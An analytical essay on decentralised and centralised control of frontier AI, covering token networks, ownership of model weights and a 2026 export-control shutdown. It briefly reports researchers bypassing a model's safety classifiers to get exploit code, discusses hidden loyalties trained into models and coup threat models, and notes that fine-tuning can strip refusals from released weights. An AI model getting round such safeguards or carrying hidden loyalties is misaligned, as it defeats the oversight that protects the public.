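# Decentralised and centralised control of frontier AI: shared training, property rights and token incentives in open AGI projects

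## What can be decentralised in an AI project

Decentralised AI is the effort to build, own and run AI models through networks of independent contributors instead of inside single companies. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, now build nearly all of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. Supporters of decentralised AI think this concentration is dangerous. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), Alexander Long, founder of the start-up Pluralis Research, wrote that he aimed to create a publicly owned competitor to these companies. Funding for decentralised AI is small by industry standards. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) put the combined venture funding of six start-ups at about $145 million, and a single frontier model can cost more than that to train.

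Open AGI projects use the word "decentralised" for very different arrangements. In some, many people own the machines but a single organisation makes every decision. Whether a project is as decentralised as its founders claim therefore depends on which parts of it many people own or control.

### Training, weights and tokens

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a recipe for doing arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights. A computer runs a stretch of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the real one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Covenant-72B, a model that a network of paid participants trained over the internet, has 72 billion weights. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in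 *Covenant-72B* that its training used about 1.1 trillion tokens.

Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. The weights stay fixed, and one answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing that training took, but every user adds to the total.

The weights are a file of numbers. At two bytes per number, 72 billion weights take up about 144 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a complete copy and suitable chips can run the model, alter it or pass it on, and the original holder cannot take the copy back. This lack of control over copies causes much of the difficulty in paying the people who train a shared model.

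A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, the usual unit for the amount of computing in a training run. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per weight per text token, which gives about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP for Covenant-72B. Meta planned to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, and Long put their combined theoretical peak at about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At that peak they would do the arithmetic for Covenant-72B in 23 minutes, or in perhaps an hour at the speeds real training reaches.

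A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies, with rules for who may add the next batch of entries. A token is a unit, such as a bitcoin, that the ledger records and that holders can trade. Blockchains attract AI projects because the ledger can be programmed to create new tokens and pay them to strangers without a payroll or contract. These new tokens are called the network's emission. A token carries only the rights written into the rules, so a holder may have no vote and no share of any profit. A blockchain may also be run by a single organisation. According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, only approved computers may write to the ledger of Bittensor, the largest network in this field, and the Rao Foundation operates all of them.

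### Three ways of producing a model

Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, distinguishes three ways of producing frontier models. Under closed access, a company trains the model, keeps the weights on its own servers and sells the model's answers. Under released weights, a company pays for the training and then publishes the weights, making it an open-weight model. Under Protocol Learning, which Long proposes, participants in a network supply the computing power and receive part-ownership of the model in return.

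Long argues against relying on released weights because training costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and a company that gives the result away cannot recover that cost from it. Releasing weights makes sense for a firm that lags behind and wants developers to adopt its models, but he expects every such firm to start charging eventually. Not all of them have done so in the two years since, though his argument concerns incentives and does not depend on a date.

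The paid network would issue participants credentials in proportion to the computing they contribute to training. Running the model would require credentials, which holders could sell to users, much as a company sells access today. The weights would stay in pieces on the participants' machines, and nobody could assemble a usable copy with less computing than it would take to train the model from scratch. The scheme depends on this last condition. If one buyer could extract the weights, that buyer could run the model more cheaply in a single data centre, and users would go there. The credentials would then lose their value, and nobody would have a reason to contribute to the next model. Long acknowledged that no system in 2024 combined the technical properties he required, and in 2025 he still described training a split model over slow connections as an unsolved research problem.

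Several projects work on some version of the paid network, or on a part of it:

- Bittensor is a blockchain that pays its token, TAO, to people who compete in separate contests, or subnets, each with its own task, scoring rule and token.
- Covenant AI is the company that trained Covenant-72B on one of those subnets and left Bittensor in April 2026.
- Pluralis Research, Long's company, develops ways to train a model in pieces so that no participant ever has all of it.
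- Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines from many contributors in 2024.
- Nous Research is a start-up whose Psyche network trains a model with 40 billion weights, Consilience.
- Gensyn set out to build a market for machine-learning computing and now runs markets in which AI models settle bets about real events.
- SingularityNET, which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel co-founded in 2017, runs a marketplace where developers sell AI services for tokens.
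- Sentient works on models that anyone can download but that carry hidden fingerprints, so that an owner can recognise a copy and ask for payment.

Long's three categories are too few to cover Covenant-72B. His proposal combines paid contribution with weights that nobody can copy. A network of paid participants trained Covenant-72B, but Covenant AI then published the weights under the Apache licence, which lets anyone use them, including commercially.

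### Five things that few or many can hold

*A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, an MIT Media Lab paper by Singh, Lu and colleagues, divides the subject into data, computation and coordination. These cover what goes into a model but not who holds the finished weights or who earns from them, and "coordination" combines permission to take part with a say over the rules. A more useful division has five parts: the hardware, the right to join, possession of the weights, the power to decide, and the claim on income. Data could be a sixth, but so far it does little to distinguish these projects, because the larger training runs have drawn mostly on public collections of web text and code.

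**Hardware.** Where the machines are and who owns them are separate matters. Kryś and colleagues propose the term "distributed training" for one organisation using several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and "decentralised training" for the use of computing power that a community provides without a central coordinator, as with INTELLECT-1. Grok 3, their xAI example, had one owner and one site. GPT-4.5 and INTELLECT-1 were both trained at several sites at once, but only INTELLECT-1 spread ownership of the machines.

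Covenant-72B had about 20 separate participants, each with eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, according to the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026). The work was therefore shared among a small group with specialised hardware, rather than a large number of people with laptops. The participants also exchanged their results through Cloudflare's storage service, so the run depended on a company that a count of machine owners would leave out.

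**The right to join.** A project is permissionless if anyone can take part without an operator's approval. INTELLECT-1, which Kryś and colleagues use to illustrate decentralised training, was not permissionless. Its hardware had many owners, but Lidin and colleagues class it, along with Consilience, as a run with an approved list of participants. Covenant-72B had no approved list, and participants came and went during training. However, each one needed at least eight B200s, and a server with eight costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. A scoring program then picked whose work to use in each round.

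Places can also be limited. Bittensor's *The network* gives a default limit of 256 participants per subnet. A newcomer to a full subnet replaces the lowest-ranked member whose initial protection period has ended, so open entry does not guarantee a lasting place.

**Possession of the weights** can take three forms. One company can hold the file, anyone can hold it, or many people can hold pieces with nobody having the whole. Pluralis aims for the third. In *A Third Path*, Long (2025) calls such models "unmaterializable" and admits that never being able to see the full weights is a compromise, which he accepts because it allows the model to earn money. Users can access such a model through the network but can never download a copy. For someone who mainly worries about being cut off by a provider, a downloadable file from a large company may be worth more than a share in a model that exists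 only while the network runs.

**The power to decide** covers what to train and on which data, who may use the result, and when to change the rules. Publishing weights gives downloaders full control over their own copy but very little of this power. Long's example is Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Outsiders can download it, but they cannot see or change its training data, reuse its training code or take part in making the next version. Long competes with Meta for attention and contributors, but his description is fair on these points.

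Even a closed laboratory may not fully control the release of its models. In June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 (Hashim, 2026, *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer for a time.

Bittensor is a clear case of open entry with closed control. Anyone with the money and skill can compete there, but any two of three key holders, all employees of the Opentensor Foundation, can change the network's software. Token holders have no on-chain vote, according to Bittensor's *Governance* page. In April 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving and accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the key holders and cutting off the company's token payments, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization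 theatre'* (2026). Steeves replied that he could not suspend payments and had only sold some of his tokens, as any holder may, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He did not respond to the claim about the key holders.

Outsiders cannot settle who is right. But even by Steeves's own account, the sales changed what the network paid to Covenant AI's subnets, because Bittensor allocates new tokens partly according to how much holders have invested in each subnet. A large holder can therefore change other people's pay without any formal authority.

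Pluralis's plan has the same problem. If ownership and votes are allocated in proportion to the computing each contributor supplies, whoever supplies the most has the most say, as Long acknowledges. He also points out that large data centres could join such a network. A company that supplied 60 per cent of the computing for a training run would own 60 per cent of the model, and under simple majority voting the other contributors would have a claim on income but no control.

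**The claim on income.** Companies have long been able to sell a share of their income without giving up control. Anyone can buy Meta shares and receive part of its profits, but Mark Zuckerberg owns a small minority of the stock and still has most of the votes, through a class of shares with ten votes each. Many people therefore have copies of Llama or a share of Meta's income, but Zuckerberg can still decide what the company builds next.

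Token networks differ in where the payment comes from. The participants who trained Covenant-72B were paid a wage in newly created tokens, whose value depends on what buyers will pay for them. The tokens give no share in the model's earnings, and a model that anyone can download for free has no obvious earnings to share. At Gensyn, fees from its prediction-market app go towards buying back its token and destroying part of what it buys, according to Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing*. That can raise the price of the remaining tokens, but it pays holders nothing directly. Under Pluralis's plan, contributors would own part of the model itself and earn whenever somebody paid to use it.

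The table compares four of the projects with a closed laboratory and an open-weight one. The Pluralis row describes a plan from 2024 and 2025, while the other rows describe arrangements that people have used. Only the Pluralis plan has many holders in every column, though nobody would hold the complete weights.

| | Hardware | Right to join | Weights | Power to decide | Claim on income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
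| OpenAI (closed) | Many sites, one coordinator | Closed to outsiders | OpenAI only | Board and managers; the US government delayed one release in 2026 | Shareholders |
| Meta, Llama 2 (open-weight) | Meta's own clusters | Closed to outsiders | Anyone who accepts Meta's licence | Meta, where Zuckerberg has most votes | Shareholders |
| Bittensor (the network) | Participants' machines; the Rao Foundation runs the ledger | Anyone with funds and skill, up to a limit per subnet | Differs by subnet | Two of three key holders; subnet owners set their own tasks | Participants and investors, in tokens |
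| Covenant AI, Covenant-72B | About 20 participants with eight B200 chips each | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone, under the Apache licence | Covenant AI for the model; Bittensor's key holders for the network beneath it | Tokens for training work; the model is free |
| Prime Intellect, INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 nodes with 112 H100 chips in all | Approved participants | Anyone | Prime Intellect | The model is free; the firm's income goes to its investors |
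| Pluralis (plan) | Many owners, large and small | Anyone | Pieces only; nobody has the whole | Contributors jointly, with more say for larger ones | Contributors, in proportion to computing |

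## Deciding whether control should be spread out

Supporters of open AI projects mostly worry about power, fearing that whoever controls the best AI may one day have little need for anyone else. Their critics mostly worry about accidents and weapons, which become harder to prevent as more people can build and run dangerous models. Both sides write largely about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work at least as well as people, so many of their premises are forecasts. Events in 2026 have begun to test a few of them.

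### The case against concentration

Rulers have always needed soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the state, and these people can refuse. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow, and the attempt collapsed within three days, partly because an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI would remove this check. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and civil servants, one person could command all of them.

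Their report concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. A small group could gain control of such systems in several ways. A head of state could insist that military AI obey him personally. A developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model, which might carry over to later models if AI did most of the work of building them. The leaders of one company could also have sole access to the strongest system for a time, when nobody else could match its planning or cyberattacks.

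In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose leverage in a similar way without anyone plotting it. States and companies serve ordinary people fairly well, they argue, partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. A government that can raise its revenue from automated companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and each step in that direction may look sensible to whoever takes it. This is also a problem for open projects, because spreading AI across many owners would not remove the pressure to replace people. That pressure comes largely from competition, since a firm that keeps its staff when AI is cheaper will lose business to one that does not.

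Whether AI can replace people on this scale is an empirical question, and so far it has done so only in some fields. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's Mythos 5 model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Hacking is one of the fields that worry Davidson and his co-authors, but armies and ministries still depend on people.

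Losing the check would matter less if the owners of AI still answered to somebody else. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that a few private companies now decide who may work at the frontier and on what. Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives the example of a rule that Anthropic attached to its Fable 5 model in June 2026. The rule restricted how much the model would help people developing rival frontier models, and Anthropic at first planned to hide those limits from users, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*. Anthropic backed down after researchers protested. Konwinski objects most to the company's assumption that the decision was its own to make. I think the episode partly supports him, because one company did write the rule alone, but ordinary criticism was enough to change it.

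*AGI and World Government*, a working note from the research organisation Forethought, describes an extreme version of this worry. If AI sped up its own development enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. The note also lists the possibility that competitors would soon catch up. The outcome depends on how fast AI improves after the first AGI is built and how long the leader stays ahead, and nobody can measure either in advance.

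The remaining premise is that a fault in a model everybody uses affects everybody at once. The fault is also harder to find if few people can inspect the model. Konwinski compares AI with medicine and aviation, which became safer because outsiders could challenge assumptions and find errors.

Suppose each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of making some serious mistake. If a single developer supplies everybody, there is a 5 per cent chance that everybody suffers together. With ten developers that chance falls to about one in ten trillion, but the chance that at least one of them makes the mistake rises to 40 per cent. Ten suppliers are therefore much safer than one if the harm is a failed service or a wrong answer, but much more dangerous if one failure is enough to hurt everyone, as with an engineered virus or an uncontrollable AI system. Much of the dispute over concentration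 arises because people have different harms in mind. Real developers copy each other's methods and train on similar data, so their mistakes tend to coincide, and the benefit and the danger of having ten suppliers are both smaller than these figures suggest.

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann make an older and more hopeful case for spreading out control. They describe civilisation as an existing superintelligence made up of people, companies and machines. It has no single goal, and it serves human interests tolerably well because most dealings within it are voluntary. They would rather add AI to this arrangement than replace it with one AI whose designers hope to have given it the right values. Many AIs would serve different owners, and none would be strong enough to dominate. Their model is the US Constitution, whose drafters tried to prevent tyranny rather than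 create an ideal government.

For the plan to work, the many AIs would need secure computers, or the strongest could break into the rest. Engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but Peterson and colleagues think that a security mechanism costing even 3 per cent more than the insecure alternative is unlikely to spread widely. They also accept that a sudden leap by one AI is likelier than gradual progress. In that case the plan works only if the people behind the leap can restrain their system and choose to share it. People would also need some claim on capital to keep their bargaining power, because human labour might lose most of its value.

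### The case for keeping AI in few hands

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Nick Bostrom (2017) expected openness to do mostly good in the short run, because it spreads useful methods. He worried about the period just before very advanced AI. A developer with a clear lead can spend months on safety and still finish first, but if everybody shares code and findings, competitors stay close and a developer who stops to test falls behind. Bostrom also thought that openness would make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits to itself. On his account, openness reduces the risk that a few people misuse AI but increases the risk that nobody keeps it under control.

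*Should there be just one Western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) examines the opposite extreme, merging Western AGI work into one project, probably with heavy US government involvement. A single project would end racing among Western companies. Its effect on the race with China is harder to predict, because pooled resources could widen the US lead and reduce the pressure to hurry, or they could prompt China to speed up.

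An agreed pause is also easier to arrange when there are few developers. In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay saying that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. The Center for AI Safety reported that Anthropic did not offer to stop alone, because less cautious developers would then catch up. Goertzel (2026) replies in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1* that such a pause assumes, without saying so, that frontier AI needs huge data centres that are easy to find, because otherwise inspectors could not check that developers had stopped. He expects his own system, Hyperon, which combines neural networks with logical reasoning and other methods, to run on large networks of ordinary computers.

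That reply depends on a forecast about software that has yet to match the leading models, and frontier training still takes place in large data centres. The forecast also weakens the case for the open projects in one respect, because a network that trained a frontier model on scattered machines would remove one of the few practical ways to enforce a pause, whether or not its founders wanted one.

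Another objection to spreading AI out is security. Someone trying to steal the weights has fewer buildings, networks and employees to attack if there is a single well-guarded project. Hadshar and Davidson count this in favour of merging projects, but a government able to protect one laboratory to the standard of a military secret could perhaps protect three or four. Goertzel argues that secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead, because spies and hackers erode it. He would rely on a network whose abilities a single copy could not reproduce, but this approach is still unproven. Neither answer applies to a project that publishes its weights, as Covenant AI did, because anyone can download them.

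The hardest objection for open projects is that dangerous abilities spread with access. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but somebody with the weights can remove the refusals by further training. The usual reply is that the abilities spread within months anyway, and that defenders gain from access too. For example, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in a single release after an early version of Mythos found them.

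His other numbers are less reassuring. By late May 2026 Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and the projects had patched 97, or about 6 per cent. Most of the flaws are not working exploits, but the figures suggest that AI finds weaknesses much faster than volunteers can repair them. If so, delaying attackers' access to the same ability by a few months would be worthwhile, provided that defenders kept theirs.

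The reply is weaker still for biology, because nobody can patch a virus that is already spreading. Goertzel concedes that an attacker might need an advantage in only one field, while defenders need to be good enough in all of them, and that an AI with a tenth of the open network's general intelligence might be enough to help terrorists design a pathogen. He answers that secrecy in large companies would not give reliable protection either, because of espionage and reverse engineering. That is a reason to doubt secrecy over the long run, but it does not show that publishing early is harmless.

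Unlike most advocates on either side, Goertzel plainly states the conditions his conclusion depends on. The table lists all seven as questions, with the answer that would support the case for an open network and a short note on the current situation.

| Condition | Question | Answer that helps an open network | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does AGI need giant data centres that governments can watch? | No | Frontier training still uses them |
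| Observability | Can people see what the system is doing and whether it has changed itself? | Yes | Poor for language models; Goertzel says Hyperon's reasoning is readable |
| Takeoff | Will AI improve itself gradually or in a sudden leap? | Gradually | Unknown |
| Forkability | Can one group take a copy and run it alone? | No | Anyone can copy Covenant-72B |
| Lead-scaling | Does the whole network improve faster than a breakaway copy? | Yes | No network has shown this at the frontier |
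| Offence and defence | Does early access help attackers or defenders more? | Defenders | Mixed: patching lags far behind discovery |
| Stewardship | Do those in charge mean well, and are they competent? | Yes, and they are many | Any two of three key holders can change Bittensor's software |

The first six are questions of fact or engineering that experience could settle. Stewardship is partly a question of values, because people disagree about whose interests a steward should put first. Goertzel admits that the largest token holders can take control of a network where voting power depends on token holdings, and he describes a robust constitution for his own network as a design goal.

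Hadshar and Davidson think it is very unclear whether merging AI projects into one would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably do harm because it would concentrate power, and they would rather work on safeguards that help whether or not the projects merge. Their guess gives only limited support to open networks like Bittensor, because an argument against a single government programme is not a reason to prefer an open network to the middle option of several competing companies under ordinary law, which is roughly the present arrangement.

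### The export-control order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive security work. A week earlier President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government before new models are released.

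Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of this.

At 5.21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

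The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without public notice or comment. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never for a model that people use over the internet. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had told companies in three advisory opinions since 2009 that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was still considering a bill to extend export control law to remote access.

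The two sides disagree about what happened before the letter. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that Anthropic had refused a government request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he described the bypass as serious enough to make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. In its own tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, could also reproduce the demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in these results, but the government has published neither its evidence nor the order, so outsiders have nothing to compare them with.

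On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, and access returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, listed the company's commitments in a letter that Reuters saw, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in its models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, report malicious activity, and give government testers earlier access to its most capable models.

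Critics of concentration thought the order showed how much depends on a single point of control. In *The Anthropic Fable Farce*, Goertzel took it as near-experimental proof that nobody can lock down advanced AI, since he said the closed model could not stay available for forty-eight hours (it in fact lasted three days). He expected any nationality check to fail too, because criminals already buy verified accounts and use deepfakes to pass identity tests, and he thought companies would end up storing millions of passports for hackers to steal. *Who pulls the plug*, by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, argues that relying on a foreign company creates a single point of failure that neither British organisations nor their government can control.

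Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that the department had acted against Anthropic alone, four months after the Department of War had labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and that some people suspected a campaign against it. If they are right, an official used control over one company's servers for a purpose that the public could not examine, which is a small example of what critics of concentration fear. But this remains a suspicion. The Amazon finding was real, and the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 that month.

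The other reading is that a government needed to stop a model and did so in an evening. Chamberlain Hrdlicka, a US law firm, stressed that the order took effect immediately, with no time for litigation or negotiation. The Center for AI Safety gave a possible justification for such power. Anthropic itself had judged the same model without safeguards too dangerous for general release, so the public version might carry much of the same risk if users could easily defeat its safeguards. On this view the eighteen-day halt worked as a recall should, since the company fixed the reported fault and then resumed sales.

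I think the stop clearly succeeded in cutting off access, but there is little evidence that it prevented harm. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls can work only where there is a physical chokepoint. But Anthropic's servers were the chokepoint for a model that users reach over the internet, and the control took effect within hours. It could not keep people from getting such abilities elsewhere. In the week of the order, Moonshot released K2.7-Code, a coding model that anyone may download, and another Chinese company, Z.ai, published the weights of GLM-5.2 days later, though Krikorian does not claim that either equalled Mythos. More than 80 security specialists called the shutdown reckless, partly because defenders lost their tools while attackers could turn to other models.

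Much of the complaint, though, is about how officials used their ability to shut a model down. Krikorian wanted a published threshold, written reasons and a way to contest the decision. Days earlier, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors find too risky, with protection against political favouritism. A law could provide all of this without decentralising control. Sharing a model across many machines in many countries would help protect it from arbitrary shutdowns, but would also make justified ones much harder. How much that matters depends on whether a future model is ever dangerous enough to need halting quickly.

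### What decentralised training adds to open weights

Someone who had an open-weight model on their own machines on 12 June could keep using it when Anthropic's servers stopped responding. The best open-weight models are close to the frontier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the strongest one, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026, and that the strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Raschka used benchmark scores, which measure some skills better than others. Epoch AI found a longer gap for hacking alone in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

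In June, Goertzel predicted that if the ban held, a Chinese company would release a model more capable than Mythos to everyone within three to six months. On Epoch AI's estimate, open-weight models would match the hacking skills of Fable 5's underlying model around the turn of the year. His timeline was therefore somewhat short, but he was roughly right about the direction. Restricting American companies would probably delay the spread of such abilities by only months.

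The gap is small enough that decentralised training adds little today for most users who fear losing access, since they can download a far more capable model than Covenant-72B or INTELLECT-1. The gap matters more to people who worry about concentrated power, because both comparisons leave out models that companies have not released. A laboratory may use a stronger system internally for months, and the scenario in *AI-enabled coups* depends on that kind of exclusive access. A three-month gap would also matter more if AI began to improve itself quickly. Access to the weights does not put people on equal terms either, because whoever owns the most chips can run the most copies. A large company could do far more with Kimi K3.1 Pro than a university with one server.

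A decentralised network that could train its own successor models would add a supply of future models that does not depend on a few companies' decisions to publish. The leading open weights come from a small number of firms, most of them Chinese, and any of these firms could stop publishing for the commercial reasons that Long gives or because its government told it to.

Spreading out control as insurance has its own weaknesses. Covenant AI left Bittensor a month after the Covenant-72B researchers described the run, so a network can lose the people who know how to train models even while its ledger keeps running. Contributors would also have no say over what goes into the next model unless the project's rules gave them one.

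Other remedies for concentrated control do not need a network. Konwinski proposes a research commons in which universities, philanthropists, companies and governments fund frontier-scale computing for independent scientists. He concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest laboratories, and he rejects unconditional openness. Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards within existing companies and governments, through rules against AI systems that help with a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to strong systems for more than one institution. These safeguards would do more than a token network could about models that companies keep to themselves, but they depend on companies and governments accepting limits on their own power.

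Whether decentralised training is worth its cost as insurance depends on how likely open model releases are to stop, and on whether a network could then produce a model people would want to use. Such a network needs money long before it produces a model, and contributors will want to know what they will get in return.

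## Choosing what contributors will own

Lawyers often describe ownership as a bundle of rights that an owner can split up. A landlord who lets a flat gives the tenant the right to live there and to keep strangers out, but still collects the rent and can sell the building. The bundle for an AI model has five main parts:

- using the model, by running it;
- excluding others, by stopping people who have not paid from running it;
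- taking income when other people pay to use it;
- selling any of these rights to somebody else;
- deciding whatever no contract or rule has settled, which economists call residual control.

The last right matters because a shared model would raise many questions that nobody settled beforehand. For example, a government might offer a large sum for exclusive use, a tester might find a dangerous ability, or a rival might ask to train a new model from the old weights.

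### Why the unsettled decisions matter

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) and Hart and John Moore's *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990) argued that ownership matters because contracts are always incomplete. When someone spends money on a thing that is worth most within one relationship, and an event later comes up that the contract does not cover, the parties have to bargain. Because the money is already spent, whoever has residual control gets the better deal. Those without control foresee this, so they invest too little or stay away.

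Suppose someone contributes $100,000 worth of GPU time to training a model, and this adds $180,000 to what the finished model earns. The organiser holds the weights, and the contract promises the contributor only "a fair share of revenue". After training, the organiser builds the model into another product, so the model has no separate revenue and the two must renegotiate. The contributor cannot recover the GPU time, and the work is worth nothing outside the model. If they split the $180,000 evenly, the contributor gets $90,000 and loses $10,000. A contributor who expected this would refuse, even though the work would have created a net $80,000 of value.

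If the lender has a right to license part of the model independently for $60,000, the bargaining starts from that amount. The lender gets the $60,000 plus half of the remaining $120,000, for a total of $120,000, so lending is worthwhile.

But the organiser's share falls from $90,000 to $60,000, which may be too little to repay the work of designing the training run. Under the theory, control should therefore go to the people whose irreversible investment matters most. Hart and Moore also found that giving several people a veto over the same asset is usually a mistake, because each can hold up the others. In a network with thousands of contributors, a vote does little to protect a small holder. Rules that are hard to change would protect small holders better.

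A GPU lender also risks less than a supplier who builds a factory beside its only customer, because the lender can move its chips to another job the next day. It can lose only the payment for unpaid hours already worked. A project that paid cash every hour would not need to offer ownership, which matters most when a project cannot pay until its model earns revenue.

### Shares, with and without control

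A company share normally gives its holder income, a vote and the right to sell the share. It gives no right to use the company's products, and the company exercises the right to exclude others on behalf of all its shareholders.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes developing AGI in one or more companies whose shares people and governments worldwide could buy. Governments would still set safety rules and could block products. In his example, anyone may buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class B shares carry 10 votes and Class C shares 1,000, and the company could reserve both for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. A single country might own up to 20 per cent.

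Bostrom worries about a political version of the lender's problem, in which a government seizes the company once it becomes valuable. He wants influential people in many countries to own shares so that they have a reason to defend its property rights. He also suggests spreading data centres across countries and giving a group of governments cryptographic keys. The data centres would stop unless enough of those governments kept sending approval, but no single government could halt them.

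Bostrom admits that shares would go mostly to people with money, but he thinks the realistic alternatives are worse. He compares them using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. He puts global share ownership at roughly 0.90 to 0.92. A US government project in which every American had an equal stake, and nobody else had any, would score about 0.96. The gap is narrow, and the measure does not show who gains. An American with no savings would do better from an equal national stake than from permission to buy shares. The comparison also treats a share as a unit of influence, which it often is not.

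Anthropic's flotation is an example. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Income | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, but no more than 49.9% of general votes in total |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
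| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | On a few matters only |
| F | One share, held by a company of seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of general votes |
| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |

Anthropic's prospectus warns Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. New stock cannot dilute the founders' share, which lapses only when fewer than three of the seven remain in their holding company for 90 days. Any four of them can direct it, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. After it lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which companies once commonly used to slow hostile takeovers, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

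The trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. It cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, but it can replace the directors who could. However, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Much of the residual control therefore rests with seven people, who together own about 13 per cent of the outstanding shares. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave the seven with a claim on under 3 per cent of the income but still 50.1 per cent of general votes.

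Investors accepted these terms readily. Anthropic priced the shares at $83, above its planned range, and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). It set aside up to 20 per cent of the shares on offer for retail investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). The offering provided the wide access Bostrom wanted, but very little of the influence. He had himself suggested special share classes as a way to persuade founders to list their companies.

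The sale shows that people will pay a great deal for income without control. But Anthropic's buyers also had disclosure rules, courts and an easy way to sell, and they were buying into a company with $17 billion of revenue in its latest quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A network asking strangers to train a model that does not exist yet can offer little of this, so it would probably have to give them more of the bundle of rights or sell its claims cheaply.

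### Tokens and access credentials

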